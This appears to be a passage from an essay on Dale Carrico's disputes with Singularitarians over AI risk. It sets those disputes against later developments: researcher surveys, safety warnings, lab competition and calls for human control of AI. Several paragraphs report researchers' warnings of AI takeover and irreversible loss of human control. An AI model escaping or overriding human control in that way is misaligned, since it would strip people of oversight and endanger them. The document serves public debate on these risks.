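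"Utilitarian" also proposed a professional survey of what AI researchers believed, modelled on those of climate experts for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and offered to pay for it. Carrico replied to other parts of the comment but not to this proposal. He should have welcomed it, since he was the one appealing to consensus and neither side had figures for what AI researchers thought about superintelligence. Other people later ran surveys of AI researchers.

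### Futurity and "The Future"

Carrico feared rule by experts but also appealed to scientific consensus, and he drew on Hannah Arendt to reconcile the two. In an essay on the conquest of space, she argued that science can put a man on the Moon but cannot determine whether this makes humanity greater. Scientists have to discuss that question as citizens, in everyday language, with everyone else. Carrico concluded that scientists and teachers must explain new techniques well enough for the people they affect to weigh them, even if this slows development, and that people whose aims clash must work out a compromise themselves.

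His idea of "futurity" also owes much to Arendt, particularly her concept of "natality". Each birth brings someone new into the world, and nobody can predict what that person will do. Arendt thought every political act repeats this event, because it starts something whose consequences the person acting cannot foresee. Carrico thinks the future stays open because many different people are acting in this way at once.

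Carrico wrote that people cannot know how their actions will affect what they take to be their limits. If that is true, he had no basis for putting the chance of advanced AI close to zero, as he did in 2007.

Carrico went further and called it a kind of violence to replace futurity with one group's picture of "The Future". He was following Arendt, who used "power" for people's ability to act together and "violence" for the use of instruments to force an outcome. Someone who brings a gun into a public meeting destroys the power of the people there, because they can no longer decide anything together. Carrico thought that people also lose this power when someone treats them as material for a plan. "Violence" is much too strong a word for publishing a forecast, though it is less far-fetched for a project to build a machine that would settle everyone's future.

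In his October 2007 reply to Anissimov on Amor Mundi, Carrico described the Singularity Institute's project as a race in which the good geniuses must build the good "Robot God" before the bad geniuses build a bad one. If the Institute had succeeded, a handful of programmers would have chosen the goals of the most powerful thing on Earth. This objection does not depend on the project resembling a religion, and it is stronger if the Institute was right about what a superintelligence could do. The disagreement was also partly about values. "Utilitarian" noticed that Carrico treated democracy as good in itself, while others might value it for its results, and agreed with him only where their values overlapped.

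However, warning that AI might kill everyone is different from choosing one future on everybody else's behalf. Extinction would permanently end all disagreement, so anyone who values futurity has a strong reason to prevent it.

Michel Bauwens's P2P Foundation, which promotes cooperation between equals over networks, agreed with Carrico about the political danger. In the foundation's introduction to his work, the writer recalls reaching a similar view in 1997–98 while working on *TechnoCalyps*, a documentary about transhumanism. An atheist friend was delighted by the promise of escaping human limits without religion, but the writer decided transhumanism was itself largely a religious project, though its supporters would not admit it.

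Even so, the Foundation was willing to work with democratically minded transhumanists. In the text it reprinted, Carrico wanted people who took up superlative ideas to be "exposed and marginalized" whenever they presented those ideas as scientific or democratic. The Foundation's approach fits his theory better than his own does, because if the future should stay open to everyone with a stake in it, that includes people whose hopes he found ridiculous.

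### A 5% chance of catastrophe

Carrico told "Utilitarian" that he did not object to democratic debate about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or permanent ruin for humanity. He objected that discussion of them had begun to sound like the war on terror. The P2P Foundation quotes him as saying that such discussion sends public debate down "corporate-militarist avenues" such as geoengineering, enormous infrastructure projects and centralised responses. If a danger is large and urgent enough, officials can say there is no time to consult anyone, and companies can sell them expensive protection.

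Anissimov asked in 2009 how talk of Friendly AI could help oil companies or military contractors more than their own lobbyists did. He added that the organisations Carrico feared had little money or influence. Carrico said he had answered this many times and would not do so again. A better reply would have given one example of a security budget that grew because of such talk.

Carrico's "goofog" parody, written in answer to Roko, attacks the reasoning behind these appeals. In it, Professor Zed has a 5% chance of killing a billion people, an expected loss of 50 million lives. If the billion dollars the institute wants were certain to remove the danger, each life would cost $20 to save. Once the institute raises the death toll to five billion, the cost falls to $4 and the donation looks five times better, even though nobody has learned anything new about Professor Zed.

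Another institute could invent a Professor Y with the same figures, and a donor would have no way to choose between them. The calculation also assumes that the donation would work, and a frightened donor may forget to ask whether it would.

The parody does not work against an argument that gives independent grounds for the 5%. If chemists had inspected Zed's laboratory and put the chance of a leak at 5%, ignoring them would be reckless, just as boarding an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing would be. The source of the number therefore matters. Carrico said that the Singularitarians had made theirs up, and he was right to demand their reasons. But the day after the parody, he wrote on Amor Mundi that he did not "utterly" discount the 5% risk and was not certain that nothing like their scenarios would happen. Having granted that much, he needed a further reason for spending nothing on the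 problem, and Roko had asked only for contingency plans.

One of Carrico's allies tried to supply a rule for such cases by quoting a 1959 interview with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell said that if a mistake would be utterly disastrous, people should act only on what they think is probably true. His example was burning heretics, which would be terrible if there were even a slight chance that the theology behind it was false. "Utilitarian" replied that this rule would exclude almost all political action, because one person's chance of changing a policy is nearer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. It would also exclude donations to malaria or cancer research.

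The reply works for donations, but Russell was talking about acts that do great harm if the belief behind them is wrong. A gift to a research institute is rarely such an act, though "Utilitarian" accepted that the same money could save lives through proven treatments such as oral rehydration. Emergency police powers or a pre-emptive war could easily do great harm. Russell's rule therefore gives little reason to oppose studying a 5% risk, but good reason to oppose drastic government measures based on one, which were Carrico's main political worry.

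### Treaties, tribunals and malware

Carrico's own programme included ending secret military budgets and operations, regulating automated weapons by treaty, making war unprofitable, and supporting international courts for war crimes and human rights. He also wanted countries to work together to monitor and police malicious software. He argued on Amor Mundi that only companies and armies would have the money, the will and the permission to build anything like a superintelligence, so anyone who feared one should try to limit the power of those organisations now.

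Carrico dismissed the possibility that a small group might build a superintelligent AI first. If the Singularity Institute ever came close, he expected the authorities to shut its laboratory and jail its staff as "net-criminals or even terrorists (and a good job too)". He was relying on the police powers whose growth he feared elsewhere. He also assumed that the authorities would recognise a dangerous AI project in time, which would require someone to have studied the danger beforehand.

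Carrico thought this kind of preparation was unnecessary. He told "Utilitarian" that people's solutions to today's problems become an "archive" for dealing with later ones. In the text the P2P Foundation reprinted, he added that even if something like superintelligence arrived, it would result from a long series of smaller struggles over particular technologies. He did not think futurists could clarify any of those struggles by arguing about them years in advance.

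This is how societies have usually learned to live with dangerous technology. It works when change is gradual and people survive their early mistakes. Yudkowsky's case rested on the possibility that a self-improving AI would advance too suddenly and that people would not survive an early mistake. Even if he was right, Carrico's treaties would make armies less dangerous, and ending secret budgets would let the public see more of what governments were building. But a treaty on automated weapons would not apply to a civilian laboratory that lost control of its own system.

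## The arguments set against what AI has since become

Beneath Carrico's reply to Nick Tarleton, which he posted on 28 September 2007, an anonymous commenter asked which technical advances would justify serious work on AI timelines and safety, and offered six candidates:

- translation better than that of nine in ten human translators
- object recognition better than people's
- understandable proofs of major open problems in mathematics
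- a medical system that can plan and start all of a patient's treatment, including surgery
- a simulated mouse brain that can run a mouse's body convincingly
- a theory of intelligence, built into a learning system, that most computer scientists expect to reach human ability in every field within five years

James Fehlinger, an ally of Carrico, replied that the first four would be "pretty interesting developments". Carrico's only comment in the thread came before the list, so he never accepted it as a test. The list is still useful because it shows what people on both sides thought a surprising advance would look like.

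### How the list turned out

Object recognition came first. In 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The human error rate usually cited for comparison was 5.1%, though it came mainly from one person who had practised on the categories. Sorting photographs is also only a small part of seeing.

The mathematical condition has also been met. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

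Translation is harder to score because contests usually compare a program with one or two human versions, not with a ranked population of translators. Language models now translate ordinary text between widely used languages well enough to compete with professionals, so the commenter's condition is probably met for those languages. It is much less certain for languages with little written text to learn from.

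The medical condition requires far more than anyone has shown. In 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out one stage of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery, without a surgeon at the controls. It did so on eight organs taken from pigs. The mouse brain condition is also some way from being met. Later in 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues simulated a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, but the simulation did not control a body.

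The commenter later explained that the sixth item was a reductio. If people waited until most computer scientists expected human-level AI within five years, they would have no time for long preparations. The commenter compared this with the Washington–Moscow hotline and the rules for securing warheads, which governments developed after they had the bomb but could have started earlier.

Two of Fehlinger's four interesting developments have happened, a third probably has, and the fourth has not. But he had only called them interesting, and his main objection was that nobody had shown AI to be possible. He thought public discussion of nuclear weapons should have begun around 1939, when Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt, because by then physicists knew that a fission weapon was possible.

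The commenter answered that human brains prove intelligence is possible, although many more engineering steps lay between a brain and an AI than between a chain reaction and a bomb. Uncertainty about those steps was a reason to care less about AI, but not to ignore it. If nine in ten new HIV drugs fail in trials, a new drug is still worth a tenth of a certain success. This was the better argument in 2007, and it did not depend on AI arriving soon. The commenter thought human-level AI extremely unlikely within ten years.

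Fehlinger also predicted that a "symbol-juggling" intelligence would never happen. He relied on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that common sense is mostly know-how, such as knowing what matters in a situation, and that programmers could not write it all down as facts and rules. Dreyfus and Fehlinger look largely right about that method. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting billions of numerical connections, and nobody programmed their common sense as rules. But Fehlinger treated the failure of one method as a reason to dismiss worries about AI safety, and those worries apply to any sufficiently capable machine, however people build it.

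The method that worked also needed enormous amounts of computing. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that language models improved predictably with more computing power, more data and larger networks. Carrico's comparison of faster chips to a growing pile of abacuses was therefore misleading, although the chips also needed the right programs.

### "AI has never yet arrived"

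Two days after the AI researcher Marvin Minsky died in January 2016, Carrico (2016) wrote in *Minsky Thensky* that enthusiasts had predicted AI for generations and that "AI has never yet arrived". The next day, *Nature* published DeepMind's account of AlphaGo, a program that had beaten a professional player at the board game Go.

AlphaGo could only play Go, so it did not refute him. The general-purpose models of 2026 come much closer. The same model can translate a contract, write software and work on a mathematical proof, and most people would call that artificial intelligence. Carrico could still deny it, since he thought of intelligence as something bodily and social. But a machine's lack of intelligence in that sense doesn't show that it can't do a particular task.

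His post also made the moral complaint that calling machines intelligent belittles people, whose dignity demands recognition and support. As evidence, he quoted Minsky as saying that "the masses don't have any clear-cut goals or purpose" and that ordinary citizens would not know what to do with eternal life. Later progress in AI does not answer this complaint, because an employer who treats staff as slow computers wrongs them equally whether the computers are good or bad.

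Carrico and Richard Jones both mocked futurists for expecting AI, nanotechnology and immortality to arrive together, and so far they have not. No treatment has enabled anyone to outlive Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122 after the longest documented human life, and nobody has built the general-purpose molecular factory that was supposed to make goods almost free. Some Singularitarians would reply that superintelligence was always supposed to deliver the other two. That may be so, but they would then depend on a machine that nobody has yet built.

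### What AI researchers came to believe

Carrico's argument from scientific standing depended on who was worried, and far more scientists are worried now. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) still described people who ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. The median expert in its survey gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by some point between 2040 and 2050. Carrico might have objected that Bostrom, a prominent transhumanist, was not a neutral pollster.

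That objection does not work against the statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computer science's highest prize for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Carrico had complained that scientists rarely cited the futurists' heroes, but scientists cite Hinton and Bengio very often.

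Surveys are better evidence than signed statements, because people who sign a statement select themselves. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to one question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

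That median is the same 5% that Carrico had accused the Singularitarians of making up. The survey shows that the number was not unique to a sect, but not that the true risk is 5%, which nobody has a way to measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the headlines that followed.

Researchers who put the risk at 5% may still worry more about something else. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Existential threat was not their main answer. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, the most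 capable systems, though some may have had reasons other than extinction.

Individual warnings have become much starker:

- The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high".
- Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%.
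- Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports.

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. At the same event Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia.

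Many people who work on AI safety chose the field because they were already worried, so their estimates probably skew high. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a median estimate of about 50% before the event, ten times the researchers' figure, and the study attributes part of the gap to who chose to attend. Hinton is harder to discount this way because he spent decades building neural networks before he began to warn about them.

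### Who built it

In 2007 Carrico predicted on Amor Mundi that the authorities would shut down the Singularity Institute if it came close to success, and that otherwise only "corporate-militarists" could build anything like a superintelligence.

Large companies did build the leading systems, and they work with militaries. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Carrico was right about the role of money, and right that a small nonprofit would not build such systems by itself.

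He did not expect the Institute's ideas to reach the companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, spoke that year at the Institute's Singularity Summit. The investor Peter Thiel, who funded the Institute, became one of DeepMind's first backers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

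Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a long-standing donor to the Institute, led its first large funding round. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Institute, later sat on Anthropic's board.

Nobody had to choose between a secret laboratory and a corporation. People who took the Singularitarians' ideas seriously founded companies or invested in them, and no police force closed them down. Carrico's forecast was wrong, but these events are good evidence for his older claim that a fringe can supply ideas to the powerful. His 2007 posts had named no examples of this.

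By 2016 Carrico had noticed some of the connections. On New Year's Day that year, he published a post attacking an essay in which Yudkowsky had admired the intelligence and vitality of rich executives. Carrico wrote that Yudkowsky was hardly celebrated but was "taken seriously by people who are taken seriously", and named Bostrom, Thiel and Musk. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced its launch with Musk and Thiel among its backers.

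The Institute itself, now called MIRI, came instead to support government restrictions on AI. Yudkowsky, who had opposed regulation in 2001, called in *Time* in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and in 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues for an international ban. Carrico had predicted that governments would take roughly this kind of action against Yudkowsky.

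### The politics of the warnings

Carrico feared that talk of enormous dangers would give governments and companies an excuse for force and secrecy. The clearest example in his favour is Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which says governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky proposed this to enforce an international agreement, so it was more than an excuse for militarism, but he was still justifying bombing on the basis of a forecast.

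The competition among the laboratories also resembles the "Robot God arms race" that Carrico mocked in 2007. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that September, as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The idea of such a race, which Carrico had called "complete and utter foolishness", turned out to be a fair description of how companies would behave.

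Carrico did not foresee that fear of superintelligence would also lead to demands for more public control. Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could slow frontier AI if the risks outpaced human oversight. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year.

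Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which eight in ten respondents also wanted AI kept under human control. Their demands look more like the treaties and public oversight that Carrico favoured than a request for experts to save them in secret.

It is less clear who will set the terms. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web, the suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, came from OpenAI's own chief scientist. Carrico would have recognised this arrangement, in which the companies choose both the limit and how it is measured. Martin argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could make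 a slowdown unlikely in any case.

In a series of Twitter posts, Carrico (2016) argued that futurism drifts towards reactionary politics because futurists confuse an increase in existing powers with freedom. A company that doubles its output calls this progress, although its workers may have no more say than before. The argument applies to AI however capable the machines are, and it may matter more if they are superhuman, because their owners could then do more without asking anyone.

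### Later critics and a reply

Other writers have since made similar arguments. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. They trace the pursuit of AGI through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no stated purpose to test it against, as a bridge or a drug does. They would rather have companies build narrow systems for defined tasks.

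This improves on Carrico's complaint that "intelligence" was undefined, because it explains what goes wrong in practice when the goal is vague. The history is less useful for judging the danger, because a movement with ugly origins can still be right that a machine is hard to control.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacks the same futurists, as well as plans to settle space. He says most of humanity's greatest problems are social and doubts that more "intelligence", "whatever that might mean", would solve them.

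Milan Ćirković, an astronomer sympathetic to transhumanism, replied to Becker in a hostile review, *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while asking for heavy regulation to prevent it, which he compares to buying insurance against vampires.

A critic can consistently dismiss superintelligence and support regulating AI, because AI can do harm without becoming superintelligent. Carrico took this position in 2007, when he asked for rules on automated weapons and malicious software.

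Ćirković also rejects Becker's division between social and technological problems. He uses the novelist Ursula Le Guin's description of technology as "the active human interface with the material world" to conclude that social solutions are part of technology too. Carrico also thought the two were inseparable, but he concluded that technical questions are political, while Ćirković wants to treat politics as a problem for technology to solve.

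Ćirković disagrees with Yudkowsky about AI. He dismisses predictions of extinction as "unsupported nonsense" and argues from evolution that a more advanced intelligence need not eliminate people, just as mammals spread without eliminating birds or lizards. These examples show that coexistence is possible, but not that it is likely for any particular species. The moa, a giant flightless bird of New Zealand, died out within a few centuries of people's arrival.
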